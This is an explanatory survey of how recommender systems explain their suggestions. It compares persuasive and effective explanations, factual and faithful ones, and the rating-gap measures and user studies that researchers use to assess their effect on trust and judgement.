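# Persuasive and accurate explanations in recommender systems, and how they affect user trust

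## What explanations in recommender systems are for

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a particular user from a large collection of films, songs, products or people. Online shops, streaming services and social networks use these systems, and many show a short reason beside each suggestion, such as "Customers who bought this also bought…" or the names of two friends who like the same band. Researchers call this an explanation. The term also covers descriptions of the item shown with the recommendation.

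Companies and their users may want different things from an explanation. According to the textbook slides *Explanations in recommender systems*, a seller may want to promote particular products, while a buyer wants to make the right decision. A persuasive explanation makes a person more willing to try or buy an item, while an effective one helps them choose well by letting them predict what they will later think of it. A single explanation often does both, but the difficult cases are those that persuade without helping the person make that prediction.

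### How recommenders choose

Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, formally define the recommendation task using a utility function *f*, which assigns a number *f(u, i)* to each pair of a user *u* and an item *i*. The system recommends to *u* the item with the highest number. Most research on algorithms concerns how to learn *f* from data. The definition does not specify whose utility *f* measures. Early systems used the rating that the user would give the item, but a company can also include its own profit.

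Collaborative filtering learns *f* from the ratings of other people. In an example from Castells and Jannach, user 1 has rated the first three of five items 3, 4 and 3. User 2 gave the second and third items the same ratings as user 1, and gave the fifth a 5. User 5 gave the first and third items the same ratings as user 1, and gave the fourth a 2. A nearest-neighbour method, such as the one in the 1994 news recommender GroupLens, treats users 2 and 5 as user 1's "neighbours" and predicts from their ratings that user 1 will prefer the fifth item to the fourth. The calculation would be the same whether the items were films or vacuum cleaners.

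Content-based systems instead look for items with characteristics similar to those of items the user liked before, and they ignore other users' opinions. Most services now use hybrids, which combine both kinds of data, and then apply business rules, for instance to meet a marketing constraint. A film may therefore reach the top of the page for several reasons, but a one-line explanation can give only one or two of them.

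A newer kind of recommender lets users converse with it through a language model. They can say what they want in ordinary words, object to a suggestion, and revise their request over several turns. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) notes that the simplest versions, which only prompt a model and do not tie it to the catalogue, can hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible but false content. When the same model writes both the suggestion and the reason for it, the reason can be invented too.

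### One film, six explanations

Suppose a film service recommends the 2002 spy thriller *The Bourne Identity* to a viewer who enjoyed *Casino Royale*. The service could explain the recommendation in any of these ways.

| Explanation type | What the viewer might see |
|---|---|
| Neighbour histogram | A bar chart of 30 viewers with similar tastes: 21 gave the film four or five stars, 6 gave it three, 3 gave it one or two |
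| Item features | "A fast spy thriller with Matt Damon as an agent who has lost his memory" |
| The user's own past ratings | "You gave *Casino Royale* five stars and *Mission: Impossible* four" |
| Friends' names | "Priya and three other friends like this film" |
| A claim of past accuracy | "Our predictions have been right for you 80% of the time" |
| Free text | "You like spies on the run. The chases are superb, though some viewers find the plot cold" |

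Only the item features and the free text describe the film. The histogram shows what strangers thought of it, and with the line about past ratings, the viewer has to work out what the three films have in common. The claim of past accuracy would apply equally to any film in the catalogue.

The value of a friend's name as an explanation depends on what the viewer knows about the friend. Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, showed students and university staff unfamiliar musical artists along with either the names or the number of Facebook friends who liked them. Some participants said that a close friend with good taste made them want to listen. Others ruled out an artist because of which friend liked it, though one participant admitted that this might be a mistake. So the same type of explanation can attract some people and put off others.

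### Seven aims, and where they collide

Software offered explanations for its advice long before online shops existed. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) reviews 217 studies and traces the practice to expert systems, which applied chains of rules to reach decisions, often medical ones. Their designers hoped that explanations would make users trust the advice. The explanations were often little more than logs of the rules, which laypeople found hard to follow and which in many cases served only for debugging. Nunes and Jannach add that researchers still have no clear consensus on what makes an explanation good.

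Part of the trouble is that "good" depends on the purpose. The standard list of purposes comes from Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, who distinguish seven:

- **Transparency:** make the workings of the system clear.
- **Scrutability:** give users a way to correct the system's mistakes.
- **Trust:** make users more confident in the system.
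- **Effectiveness:** help people choose well.
- **Persuasiveness:** get people to try the item or buy it.
- **Efficiency:** shorten the time that a decision takes.
- **Satisfaction:** make the system easier or more enjoyable to use.

Some of these aims support each other. For example, an effective explanation may build trust if users find that their choices turn out well. But persuasiveness can reduce effectiveness, because a glowing description hides the reasons to reject an item. Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that an effective explanation might take the form "You might (not) like this item because…", but a seller has little reason to include the "not". Efficiency can also conflict with effectiveness, because a longer list of features may describe a camera better but takes longer to read. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on how much confidence users have in the workings it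 reveals.

*Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020) tested how well people distinguish the seven aims of explanations. Crowd workers recommended films to strangers and wrote each explanation with one assigned aim. A worker assigned to persuade promised that *Love, Simon* would bring laughter, smiles and maybe tears. Another, assigned to build trust, recommended *Back to the Future* but conceded that the reader might dislike science fiction. The 107 recipients then rated the explanations on statements about each aim. Their ratings for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency were correlated, while those for transparency and scrutability were less closely related to the others.

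We can't conclude from the ratings that persuasion and good decisions seldom conflict. Recipients rated effectiveness on reading the text, by responding to the statement that the explanation "helps me to determine how well I will like this movie". Nobody compared their expectations with their later opinions of the film. Balog and Radlinski found that explanations which appeal to people also feel helpful and trustworthy to them, which is what one would expect if people can't easily notice when a persuasive text is misleading them.

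### True explanations and accurate judgements

"Accurate" has two meanings in this field. It can mean that what an explanation states is correct, or that the explanation leads the user to judge the item accurately, which is called effectiveness. An explanation can be accurate in one sense but not the other.

An accurate explanation is both factual and faithful. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) illustrates the difference with two invented examples. In the first, a content-based system recommends *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of *Casino Royale* "because it is also in Paris". This explanation is not factual, because it makes a false statement about an item; *Casino Royale* isn't set in Paris. In the second, a collaborative system recommends the film based on other users' ratings, but the explanation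 says that the film has a spy as its hero, like others the viewer enjoys. This is true of the film and the viewer, but it is not faithful, because it misrepresents how the system arrived at the recommendation. A faithful explanation would say that people who liked those spy films also liked this one.

Neither kind of truth guarantees an effective explanation, and an explanation can be effective without being faithful. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example "It is a funny comedy". Suppose a collaborative system, which stores no genres, shows that sentence beside a film it recommends. The sentence helps someone in the mood for a comedy choose well, even though genre played no part in the selection. It is unfaithful only if the service presents it as the reason for the recommendation ("because it is a funny comedy"). Otherwise, it describes the film and makes no claim about the system. Balog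 and Radlinski call a plausible reason of this sort a justification, and reserve "explanation" for an honest account of the mechanism. Many other researchers use "explanation" for both.

It is just as common for an explanation to be accurate but unhelpful. "Customers who bought this also bought…" can be factual and faithful, yet give a customer almost no idea whether a particular blender will suit them. Selective explanations can do more damage than vague ones. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) collected short phrases from film reviews, some favourable ("suspenseful") and some not ("a bad remake", "predictable"), and varied how many of each an explanation contained. An explanation with four compliments and no complaints may contain no false statements and still be far more favourable than the reviews. Maes and colleagues would count some such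 explanations as untruthful, since they also require an explanation to be sufficiently comprehensive and to avoid framing that creates a false picture.

A false explanation can lead to an accurate judgement by luck. The *Casino Royale* fan who believes the line about Paris may expect to enjoy *The Bourne Identity*, and then enjoy it. So checking the text of explanations can't replace finding out what people think of the items afterwards.

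### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Trust is an attitude, a user's confidence that the system gives good advice, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on that advice. They usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A tired viewer may play the first film on the page without much trust in the service, and a viewer who trusts the service may ignore its recommendations to watch a DVD borrowed from a friend. Clicks and purchases therefore measure reliance, and trust only indirectly.

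Overtrust is trust greater than the system's reliability warrants. People show it when they accept poor recommendations that they could have recognized and rejected. A system that is right nine times in ten deserves considerable trust, but it will still occasionally make a poor recommendation that nobody could have spotted. Watching one bad film it recommended is therefore no evidence of overtrust. A viewer who accepts several in a row, despite warning signs on the screen each time, is more likely to be overtrusting.

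Tintarev and Masthoff define the trust aim as "increase users' confidence in the system", so an explanation that made people more confident in a bad recommender would meet it. Maes and colleagues worry about this outcome, particularly when a language model writes fluent but inaccurate text. They cite work in which persuasive explanations made users more confident in incorrect predictions.

### Selling or informing

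In 2005 the computer scientists Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney argued that an explanation should help the user reach an informed judgement, and that the goal "should not be to 'sell' the user on the item", a line Balog and colleagues quote with approval. They had compared several types of explanation in a book recommender and found that some led people to overestimate the books. They thought that in the long run effectiveness matters more than persuasiveness even for business, because people come to trust a system that helps them choose well, and they return to it. Maes and colleagues similarly say that deception may bring short-term gains but risks lasting damage to the credibility of the system and of whoever runs it.

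The opposing view is that people misjudge unfamiliar things in both directions, so a system should be free to push a little when it predicts that a listener would love a band they would otherwise pass over. In Sharma and Cosley's simple model, *R* is the rating that a user would give an item after trying it, and *L* is the user's willingness to try it. The system recommends the item with the highest *R* among those whose *L* exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5, and a band has an *R* of 8 out of 10 for some listener but an *L* of only 3. The system won't recommend it, and may instead recommend a band with an *R* of 6 that the listener is willing to hear. If an explanation naming a close friend raises the first band's *L* to 6, the system can recommend that band, and persuasion has served the listener. Sharma and Cosley suggest that more persuasive explanations for items that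 people would enjoy but are unlikely to try could help them make happy discoveries. They also expect that more persuasion in general might increase how much people use a system, though people could lose trust in it if they end up with things they dislike.

*Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Steele, 2026) makes a similar case from industry. It describes a YouTube Music system in which a language model writes reasons for trying artists the listener doesn't yet know. Steele argues that listeners often want to discover music but hesitate to choose an unfamiliar artist over a favourite, and that a stated reason makes them less hesitant. In large online experiments, the system increased both exploration and engagement. These results are good for discovery but don't settle the dispute. The experiments tested the new recommendations and the reasons together, so the reasons may account for only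 part of the increases, and a rise in exploration doesn't show whether the artists matched their descriptions.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. If a listener underestimates a band, an honest and informative explanation will also make them more willing to try it, and Bilgic and Mooney could not object to that. The camps disagree about what to do when the listener correctly believes that a new band is probably quite good but plays an old favourite anyway. To persuade this listener, an explanation has to make the band sound better than it is or appeal to something other than its merits, such as a friend's name. Whether that is worth doing depends on how reliably the system predicts *R*, since the same persuasion works just as well for a band that the listener will hate, and on how people react when they notice it. Maes and colleagues caution that users may reject even a well-meant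 attempt to broaden their tastes if they see it as manipulation.

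## How persuasion and good judgement are measured

Whether a recommender was right to push a listener towards an unfamiliar band depends on what the listener thinks of the band afterwards. Researchers test this by asking people to rate the same item twice. Bilgic and Mooney introduced this procedure in their study of book recommendations, and many later studies have copied or adapted it.

### Two ratings of one item

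The basic procedure has three steps:

1. The participant sees an explanation and rates how much they expect to like the item. This is the first rating.
2. The participant uses the item, or does something that stands in for using it, such as reading reviews.
3. The participant rates the item again. This is the second rating.

Tintarev and Masthoff reason that if an explanation gives someone an accurate and balanced idea of an item, trying the item shouldn't change their opinion much. A small gap between their ratings before and after trying it therefore suggests that the explanation was effective.

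To measure an explanation's effect, researchers must ensure that participants learn little about the item from anything else. Tintarev and Masthoff showed the film's cover beside every explanation in their first film experiment, but left it out of the second because it might have given participants extra information. Titles can do the same, since a title like *Mr. Bean's Christmas* gives participants a fair idea of what to expect.

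In *Concentrating on the Impact*, Lubos, Tran and colleagues (2023) asked 114 people to consider either a recipe or an apartment. Each participant first saw an explanation with no other information about the item, and rated how likely they were to choose it. They then received a second suggestion with a complete description, and rated that. Participants didn't know that both suggestions were the same item, so they couldn't repeat their first answer just to be consistent.

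The choice of items also affects the results. Tintarev and Masthoff picked films and cameras at random from a fixed set because they wanted to know whether explanations help people recognize poor items as well as good ones. Other researchers test only items the system recommends. If the recommender works well, most of those items will suit the participant, so an explanation that amounts to "you'll like this" will usually be right.

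Two ratings still don't show what the explanation changed, because the participant might have expected to like the item just as much without it. Bellini, Schiavone and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge-aware Autoencoders for Explainable Recommender Systems*, therefore added a rating before the explanation. Their volunteers rated at least 15 films they had seen, and the system recommended five more. The volunteers first rated these five without an explanation, rated the top two again after reading one, and gave a final rating after watching the trailers.

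### Four measures

Let *r*₀ be a person's rating of an item before the explanation, *r*₁ the first rating (after the explanation) and *r*₂ the second rating. With *n* pairs of ratings, researchers can calculate:

- Persuasiveness: (1/*n*) Σ (*r*₁ − *r*₀), the average rise in rating once people see the explanation.
- Signed rating gap: (1/*n*) Σ (*r*₁ − *r*₂). A positive value means that people overestimated the items on average, and a negative value that they underestimated them.
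- Absolute rating gap: (1/*n*) Σ |*r*₁ − *r*₂|, the average size of the error in either direction.
- Correlation between *r*₁ and *r*₂, which runs from −1 to 1. It is high if the items that people expected to like more are the ones they did like more.

Bellini and colleagues use the first formula to measure persuasiveness and the third to measure effectiveness. Persuasiveness can be negative, as it was in their study for explanations that listed randomly chosen film categories, which put people off.

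By these measures, an explanation can be both persuasive and effective. Suppose a listener expects to give a band 2 stars, raises that to 4 after reading an explanation, and gives the band 4 after hearing it. Persuasiveness is +2 and the rating gap is 0. Sharma and Cosley hoped for happy discoveries like this one. If the listener had instead given the band 2 stars after hearing it, persuasiveness would still be +2, but the rating gap would also be +2.

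Some studies don't measure persuasion and good judgement separately. Zhong and Negre (2024), in *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, collected no rating before the explanation and used the signed gap to measure both. They count an explanation as effective if the gap is near zero and as persuasive if it is above zero. "Persuasive" therefore means only that people overestimated the item, so the explanation that correctly persuaded the listener to try a 4-star band has no persuasiveness. The sign is also easy to get wrong. Zhong and Negre write that stating a film's average rating led people to underestimate films, but they report a gap of +0.30, which is an overestimate by their own formula.

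### A worked example

Suppose that a person would give five items second ratings of 5, 3, 4, 2 and 4 after using them. Three different types of explanation, A, B and C, lead to these first ratings:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Signed gap | Absolute gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second rating | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | | | |
| First rating with A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | +1.0 | 1.0 | −0.32 |
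| First rating with B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.81 |
| First rating with C | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.88 | undefined |

A makes everything sound good. The person rates items 1, 3 and 5 correctly but overestimates item 2 by two stars and item 4 by three, so the signed gap is (0 + 2 + 0 + 3 + 0)/5 = 1.0. The absolute gap is also 1.0 because there are no underestimates. The correlation is slightly negative because the person gave the two worst items the top rating.

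With B, the person makes two small errors, one in each direction. They cancel in the signed gap, (0 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0, but not in the absolute gap, (0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.4.

C is useless because it tells the person nothing about any particular item. The person guesses 3.6 each time, which happens to be the average of the second ratings. The errors are −1.4, +0.6, −0.4, +1.6 and −0.4, which also add up to zero. A researcher who reported only the signed gap would conclude that C is as effective as B. But the absolute gap is more than twice as large for C as for B, and the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by the variation in the first ratings, which is zero.

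Bilgic and Mooney were aware of the problem, and looked at the correlation as well as the average gap. Tintarev and Masthoff recommend adding the absolute gap. But Lubos and colleagues still make the mistake of reporting only signed gaps, and conclude from their small size that all the explanations they tested were effective. Their own figures cast doubt on this. One type of explanation described the bad outcomes that an item would avoid, such as interfering with a plan to lose weight. Its gap was +0.2 for apartments and −0.3 for recipes, and pooling the two gives −0.1, which is closer to zero than either. Likewise, the average gap for recipes was −0.3 across all types of explanation, but this combines a gap of 0 among men with one of −1.2 among the much smaller number of women. An underestimate of more than a point on a five-point scale suggests that the explanations didn't work well for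 women, though with so few of them it may be partly chance.

### What happens when people choose

All these measures average over every item in the study, but in real life people try only the items that appeal to them. Suppose the person in the example tries anything with a first rating of 4 or more. With A, they try all five items and on average like them 1.0 stars less than they expected. With B, they try items 1, 3 and 5, and like each exactly as much as they expected. With C, they try nothing and miss three items they would have given 4 or 5 stars.

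Bilgic and Mooney proposed measuring a "disappointment level" along these lines but didn't do so themselves. It would be a useful addition because it counts the errors that people suffer from. It can't be the only measure, though, because C causes no disappointment when nobody acts on it. A company that counted only acceptances would prefer A, which has five, to B, which has three.

Choosing by expected rating can also leave people somewhat disappointed on average, even when the errors balance out over the whole catalogue. Suppose the person is more adventurous and tries anything with a first rating of 3 or more. With B, they also try item 4, expecting 3 stars and getting 2, so their average disappointment is 0.25, even though the signed gap over all five items is zero. The error that balanced it was on item 2, which they underestimated and therefore never tried. This tends to happen in any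 system where people choose by their expectations, because they are more likely to choose items they overestimate. Users notice these disappointments but seldom find out about the good items they passed over.

Tintarev and Masthoff describe a direct measure of people's choices that Li Chen and Pearl Pu used in 2007. People pick a product with the system's help, then look through the whole catalogue and may change their minds. The fewer people who switch, the better the system has done. Tintarev and Masthoff object that this counts every choice short of the best as an equal failure. If people choose a terrible camera without explanations and a very good one with them, but a third camera would have suited them slightly better, the explanations appear to have made no difference.

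Counting how many recommendations people accept normally measures persuasion. Tintarev and Masthoff note an exception, a study in which Ido Guy and colleagues recommended people for users to add to a social network. The users already knew these people, so their decisions to accept or decline were informed.

### What distorts the measures

A participant who learns too little from an explanation may decline to give a first rating. Tintarev and Masthoff let people answer "no opinion", but found no good way to include these answers in the rating gap. Leaving them out probably makes an uninformative explanation look better than it is, because only the cases in which people felt able to answer are counted. Counting each one as the largest possible gap, which is 6 on their seven-point scale, could make an explanation that leaves people undecided look worse than one that thoroughly misleads them.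 Researchers could instead enter a 3, since undecided people would probably choose the middle of the scale if forced to answer, and the gap from there can't exceed 3. But this would hide the fact that the explanation failed. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore report "no opinion" answers separately. This was important in their fourth experiment, where the explanations with the smallest absolute gap also left the most people without an opinion.

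Ratings in the middle of the scale cause a related problem even when everyone answers. A participant may choose 4 out of 7 because the film sounds average or because they have no idea. Either way, the later rating can differ by at most 3, whereas someone who starts at 1 or 7 can be wrong by 6. If the second ratings were spread evenly over the seven points, a person who knew nothing about the films would be wrong by 1.7 points on average if they always answered 4, and by 3 if they always answered 7. An explanation that leads people to give a high or low first rating therefore risks a larger gap than one that leaves them unsure. Tintarev and Masthoff think that this may have counted against their personalized explanations, which could raise high hopes by naming a favourite actor who had only a minor part.

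The safest constant guess depends on the items in the study. If most of them are good, an explanation that makes everything sound good will produce small gaps. Tintarev and Masthoff don't necessarily consider this a fault, since favourable explanations may suit a system that shows people only things they will like. But the small gaps wouldn't carry over to a catalogue with more bad items. They advise researchers to publish the distribution of ratings along with the gap, so that readers can see whether an explanation helped users distinguish between items or merely matched the average.

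The bias is more serious when it affects the second rating. Few researchers can wait for participants to read a novel or use a camera for long, so they use reviews as a substitute. Bilgic and Mooney used online reviews of the books, and Tintarev and Masthoff used Amazon reviews in three of their four experiments. Reviews tend to be positive. The 22 cameras that Tintarev and Masthoff selected had 326 good ratings on Amazon, 19 middling ones and 25 bad ones. If the explanation and the reviews both overstate an item's quality, the two ratings will agree and the explanation will look accurate.

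Suppose the person in the worked example reads glowing reviews instead of using the five items, then gives second ratings of 5, 5, 4, 5 and 4. The gap for explanation A, which oversold two of the items, falls to zero and its correlation rises to 1. B now has a signed gap of −1.0 and an absolute gap of 1.0, so it appears to be the misleading explanation. Real reviews are rarely that uniform, but any favourable bias in them shifts the comparison in A's favour.

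Other substitutes have their own weaknesses. Bellini and colleagues used trailers, which show a few scenes and are made to sell the film. Zhong and Negre gave participants detailed information about each film. In the study by Lubos and colleagues, the apartments were imaginary, and ChatGPT had written their descriptions in the style of advertisements. A small gap in that study shows that an explanation and an advertisement made people about equally likely to choose the apartment, but not how much they would have liked living there.

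### Errors in one direction cost more

People judge overestimates and underestimates differently, but the absolute gap treats a two-star error in either direction as equally bad. Tintarev and Masthoff (2008), in *Over- and Underestimation in Different Product Domains*, studied how helpful people consider a recommender that errs in each direction. They compared four kinds of product, which differed in price and in how objectively a buyer can judge them. A light bulb, for example, is cheap and easy to judge objectively, a film is cheap but a matter of taste, and a holiday is expensive and a matter of taste.

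People considered overestimation less helpful than underestimation, especially for expensive products. This makes sense, because a buyer who overestimates a camera loses its price, while one who underestimates it can buy another. There was also a trend towards judging errors more harshly for products that can be evaluated objectively. One participant said that a wrong suggestion about a film or a holiday shouldn't count heavily against a website.

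The position of the error on the five-point scale also mattered. People objected most to gaps in the lower half, such as between 1 and 3, less to gaps that crossed the middle, such as between 2 and 4, and least to gaps between 3 and 5. This held for errors in both directions.

These are opinions about how helpful a system is, and they don't measure the harm its errors cause. They may understate the harm of underestimation, which is hard to notice because people don't try the item. Even so, they are a good reason to report the direction of errors as well as their size. Tintarev and Masthoff did so in their later experiments, though they still weighted both directions equally. Overestimation matters most for expensive purchases, which are also the hardest to test. Tintarev and Masthoff mention a study of arguments for buying particular houses, where the researchers could hardly find out whether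 people would have liked the houses once they owned them.

### Asking people whether an explanation helped

Asking people whether an explanation is helpful is far easier than collecting ratings before and after they use the item. Tintarev and Masthoff call the answer perceived effectiveness, as opposed to objective effectiveness, which is measured by the gap between the two ratings. Researchers can ask before people use the item, as Balog and Radlinski did, or afterwards ("This explanation helped me determine how well I would like this item"). Asking afterwards is better, since people at least know by then how much they liked the item.

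Nunes and Jannach found that questionnaires were the most common measure in user studies of explanations. The second most common was what they call the "explanation exposure delta", which they define as the difference between people's scores before and after they see an explanation. They trace this measure to Bilgic and Mooney and treat a small value as a sign of effectiveness, but their definition is closer to how Bellini and colleagues calculate persuasiveness. The category may therefore include studies of both effectiveness and persuasiveness, so its size is a poor guide to how many researchers checked whether people had judged the items correctly.

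Of the 190 publications in Nunes and Jannach's review that proposed a technique for generating explanations or described a tool that gave them, only 40 (21%) evaluated the explanations beyond working through a toy example. Among papers from 2010 onwards, the share was 36%. About half of the 40 evaluations were user studies, and the rest measured such things as computing speed or how many of the user's preferences an explanation mentioned. The user studies in the review were often small, with a median of 54 participants. Nunes and Jannach ran their search in August 2016 and included decades of work on expert systems, so the figures describe past rather than current practice. They called for standard procedures with objective measures, partly because people may find it hard to say how much a system has persuaded them.

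Zhong and Negre tested whether the two kinds of measure agree. They collected 147 responses to an online study in which people rated films based on six types of explanation, rated them again after seeing detailed information, and then scored the explanations from 1 to 5. The explanation "This movie is similar to movies you watched before" received the highest scores for both effectiveness (3.47) and persuasiveness (3.52). Its signed gap was −0.18, meaning that people on average rated films lower after reading it than after seeing the details. The gap was closest to zero, at −0.01, for explanations that the user would like the film in certain weather, in good health and in a good mood. Participants gave these only 3.07 for effectiveness, the second-lowest score.

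Zhong and Negre conclude that the perceived effects of explanations can differ from their real effects. That is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. The gap did not differ by a statistically significant amount between types of explanation, and a signed gap can't establish which explanations were effective. The line about weather and mood contained no information about the film, and the system had generated the situation at random. Participants may have guessed, with errors that cancelled out as they do for explanation C. If so, people were right to give the line a low score, and the measure was wrong to rate it as effective.

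## Experiments that compare explanation types before the item is used

The easiest way to compare explanation types is to show people several of them and ask how much they want the item. Participants don't have to watch a film or read a book, so researchers can test many types at once. This rating alone can measure only persuasiveness, so some researchers collect a second rating after participants have read more about the item.

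### Which explanations raise acceptance

Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl published an early and influential comparison in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000). They showed 21 explanations to 78 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. For each explanation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see the film. All the explanations were for the same film, but the researchers hid its title, so differences between the scores came from the explanations, not from anything participants had heard about the film.

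The most persuasive explanation was a histogram of neighbours' ratings, grouped into good, middling and bad. It scored 5.25, against about 4.5 for a recommendation with no added data, a difference of about an eighth of the scale's range. Some explanations scored lower than the recommendation with no added data, so a company can make an item less appealing by explaining why it was recommended.

The film's average rating among all users was one of the weakest explanations. Zhong and Negre later took one explanation each from the top, middle and bottom of Herlocker's 2000 ranking and put all three into words. These were the average rating from similar users, the percentage of all users who rated the film above 4, and the overall average. Participants rated their persuasiveness at 3.30, 3.18 and 3.01 out of 5, which matches Herlocker's order, although the differences are small.

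The second-place explanation in Herlocker's experiment is more troubling than the winning histogram. It was a claim that MovieLens had predicted correctly 80% of the time in the past, and it scored only 0.06 below the histogram, at 5.19, even though it was the only one of the 21 explanations that the researchers had not based on actual data. Because the claim would fit any film equally well, it doesn't help people tell good films from bad ones. Nunes and Jannach describe another experiment in which long and strongly confident explanations were more persuasive, so a confident tone may persuade people whether or not the system's accuracy justifies it.

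Average scores can also hide disagreement. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that naming a favourite actor had a strong persuasive effect in Herlocker's experiment, but that people's responses varied widely. They suggest that some viewers care about actors much more than others.

Participants in Herlocker's experiment had only the explanations to judge by, so the explanations had about as much influence as they could have. Participants also saw all 21 versions, so a recommendation with no explanation may have looked poor beside a chart, even if they would have accepted it on its own. The experiment covered only one film, and a histogram might have scored much lower for a film the neighbours disagreed about.

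Other studies have found that explanations have little or no effect on people's stated preferences. In *From latent factors to language* (2025), explanations written by a language model did not shift participants' stated preferences towards the recommended items. In earlier work by Lu and colleagues, ratings changed only marginally after people read an explanation, unless it came from a peer.

### Why a chart of neighbours' ratings oversells

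Herlocker and colleagues didn't ask for a second rating in this experiment, so they couldn't tell whether the histogram had raised expectations too high. Bilgic and Mooney tested this in 2005 with their book recommender. They hid the titles of 53 recommended books and had 34 participants rate them from three types of explanation: a neighbour histogram, keywords describing the book's content, and the user's own past ratings. Participants rated each book again after looking at its Amazon page.

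| Explanation type | Signed rating gap | Correlation between first and second ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour histogram | +0.74 | −0.02 |
| Keywords | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| The user's own past ratings | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The 95% confidence interval for the histogram's gap runs from 0.40 to 1.07, so the overestimation is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratings people gave based on the histogram also showed no correlation with the ratings they gave after seeing the Amazon page.

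Both results follow from how collaborative filtering selects items. A system that predicts from neighbours' ratings recommends items that those neighbours rated highly, so the histogram for a recommended item is nearly always skewed towards high ratings. Suppose the system recommends only books with an average of at least 4.2 out of 5 among 30 neighbours. Their ratings must total at least 126, which is 24 below the maximum of 150. Each rating of 3 or lower falls at least 2 points short of a 5, so at most 12 neighbours can have given one, and at least 18 must have given the book a 4 or 5. Each rating of 1 or 2 falls at least 3 points short, so at most 8 neighbours can have given one. These are the extreme cases, and most charts would show more than 18 ratings of 4 or 5.

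A tall top bar raises users' expectations for every recommended book, including those that suit them only moderately well. Because the charts look similar, they also offer little help in choosing between the books. A user who saw the histograms for the whole catalogue could allow for this, but users normally see only those for recommended items.

The histogram is a factual explanation, and it is also faithful if the system predicts from neighbours' ratings. It can still mislead, because users don't consider that the system picked the item for those ratings.

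Bilgic and Mooney's sample was small. The 53 books came from 34 people, so some people contributed more than one, and the interval probably understates the uncertainty a little. Even so, its lower end is well above zero. The correlations are much less certain. With 53 pairs of ratings, the 95% interval is about 0.08 to 0.56 for the correlation of 0.34, and about −0.04 to 0.47 for the correlation of 0.23. The experiment therefore can't establish whether keywords are better than past ratings.

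The keywords were not especially informative either. The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.34, so first ratings accounted for only about 12% of the variation in second ratings. People who saw keywords predicted their second ratings accurately on average, but were often wrong about individual books.

Hiding the titles allowed a fair comparison of the explanations, but customers in a real shop can see the author, cover and blurb. They will probably rely less on the histogram, so it may cause less overestimation in practice than it did in this experiment.

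### A ratings chart that failed to persuade

In their third experiment, Tintarev and Masthoff expected to find the same overestimation with cameras. They showed 47 people four cameras each, with one of three types of explanation. Some participants saw a bar chart of the camera's Amazon ratings, grouped into good, OK and bad. Others saw its type, brand and price. The rest saw the three features they had earlier named as most important to them, such as price, brand and zoom. Everyone rated the cameras on a seven-point scale, then read Amazon reviews and rated them again on the same scale.

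| | Ratings bar chart | Same three features for everyone | Participant's own three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating of the camera | 3.94 | 3.88 | 3.83 |
| Second rating of the camera | 4.75 | 4.78 | 4.95 |
| Signed gap | −0.77 | −0.78 | −1.08 |
| Absolute gap | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| "No opinion" instead of a first rating | 23.9% | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| Score for the explanation | 2.83 | 2.38 | 3.27 |

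People who saw the bar chart were hardly more enthusiastic than the others at first, and on average they underestimated the cameras. Several differences from the 2005 experiment could explain this.

The most obvious difference between the two experiments is that Tintarev and Masthoff chose the cameras at random, while Bilgic and Mooney used only recommended books. This probably explains less of the difference in how people reacted to the charts than it seems to, because the cameras' Amazon ratings were overwhelmingly good, so the charts were lopsided in both experiments.

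The source of the ratings in the charts probably mattered more. The book chart summarized ratings from readers with similar tastes, while the camera chart summarized ratings from everyone who had reviewed the camera. Participants complained that they couldn't tell who the reviewers were, and one said that a complete beginner would judge a camera differently from an amateur buying an expensive model.

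Participants were also suspicious of the charts. "Everybody cannot possibly rate this good," one wrote. Another found it hard to decide from six reviews. Participants took a chart more seriously when it showed more reviews and some disagreement. People may also be warier when buying a camera than when choosing a book, since a mistake costs more.

The reviews that participants read afterwards can't be the main reason. Favourable reviews would raise the second ratings and could turn an overestimate into an underestimate. But the first ratings, given before anyone had read a review, were already no higher with the chart than with the other explanations.

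The average hides some overestimation. Half the sum of the signed and absolute gaps is the part of the error that comes from overestimates. For the bar chart this is (1.77 − 0.77)/2 = 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the three fixed features and 0.40 for the participant's own features. The chart caused the most overestimation of the three, but underestimates averaging 1.27 outweighed it. Apparently some people believed the charts too readily, while others dismissed charts for cameras they later rated highly.

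### Personalized features please more and inform less

In the camera experiment, Tintarev and Masthoff expected people to judge a camera more accurately if the explanation described the features they cared about. People liked those explanations more, rating them 3.27 against 2.38 for explanations with fixed features, but their judgements were less accurate. The absolute gap between their first and second ratings of a camera was 1.88, against 1.14 with fixed features. Both differences were statistically significant. With fixed features, almost 45% of first ratings matched the second rating exactly.

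When participants in the personalized group chose their features, only 8% of the votes went to the fixed combination of type, brand and price, so its popularity doesn't explain this result.

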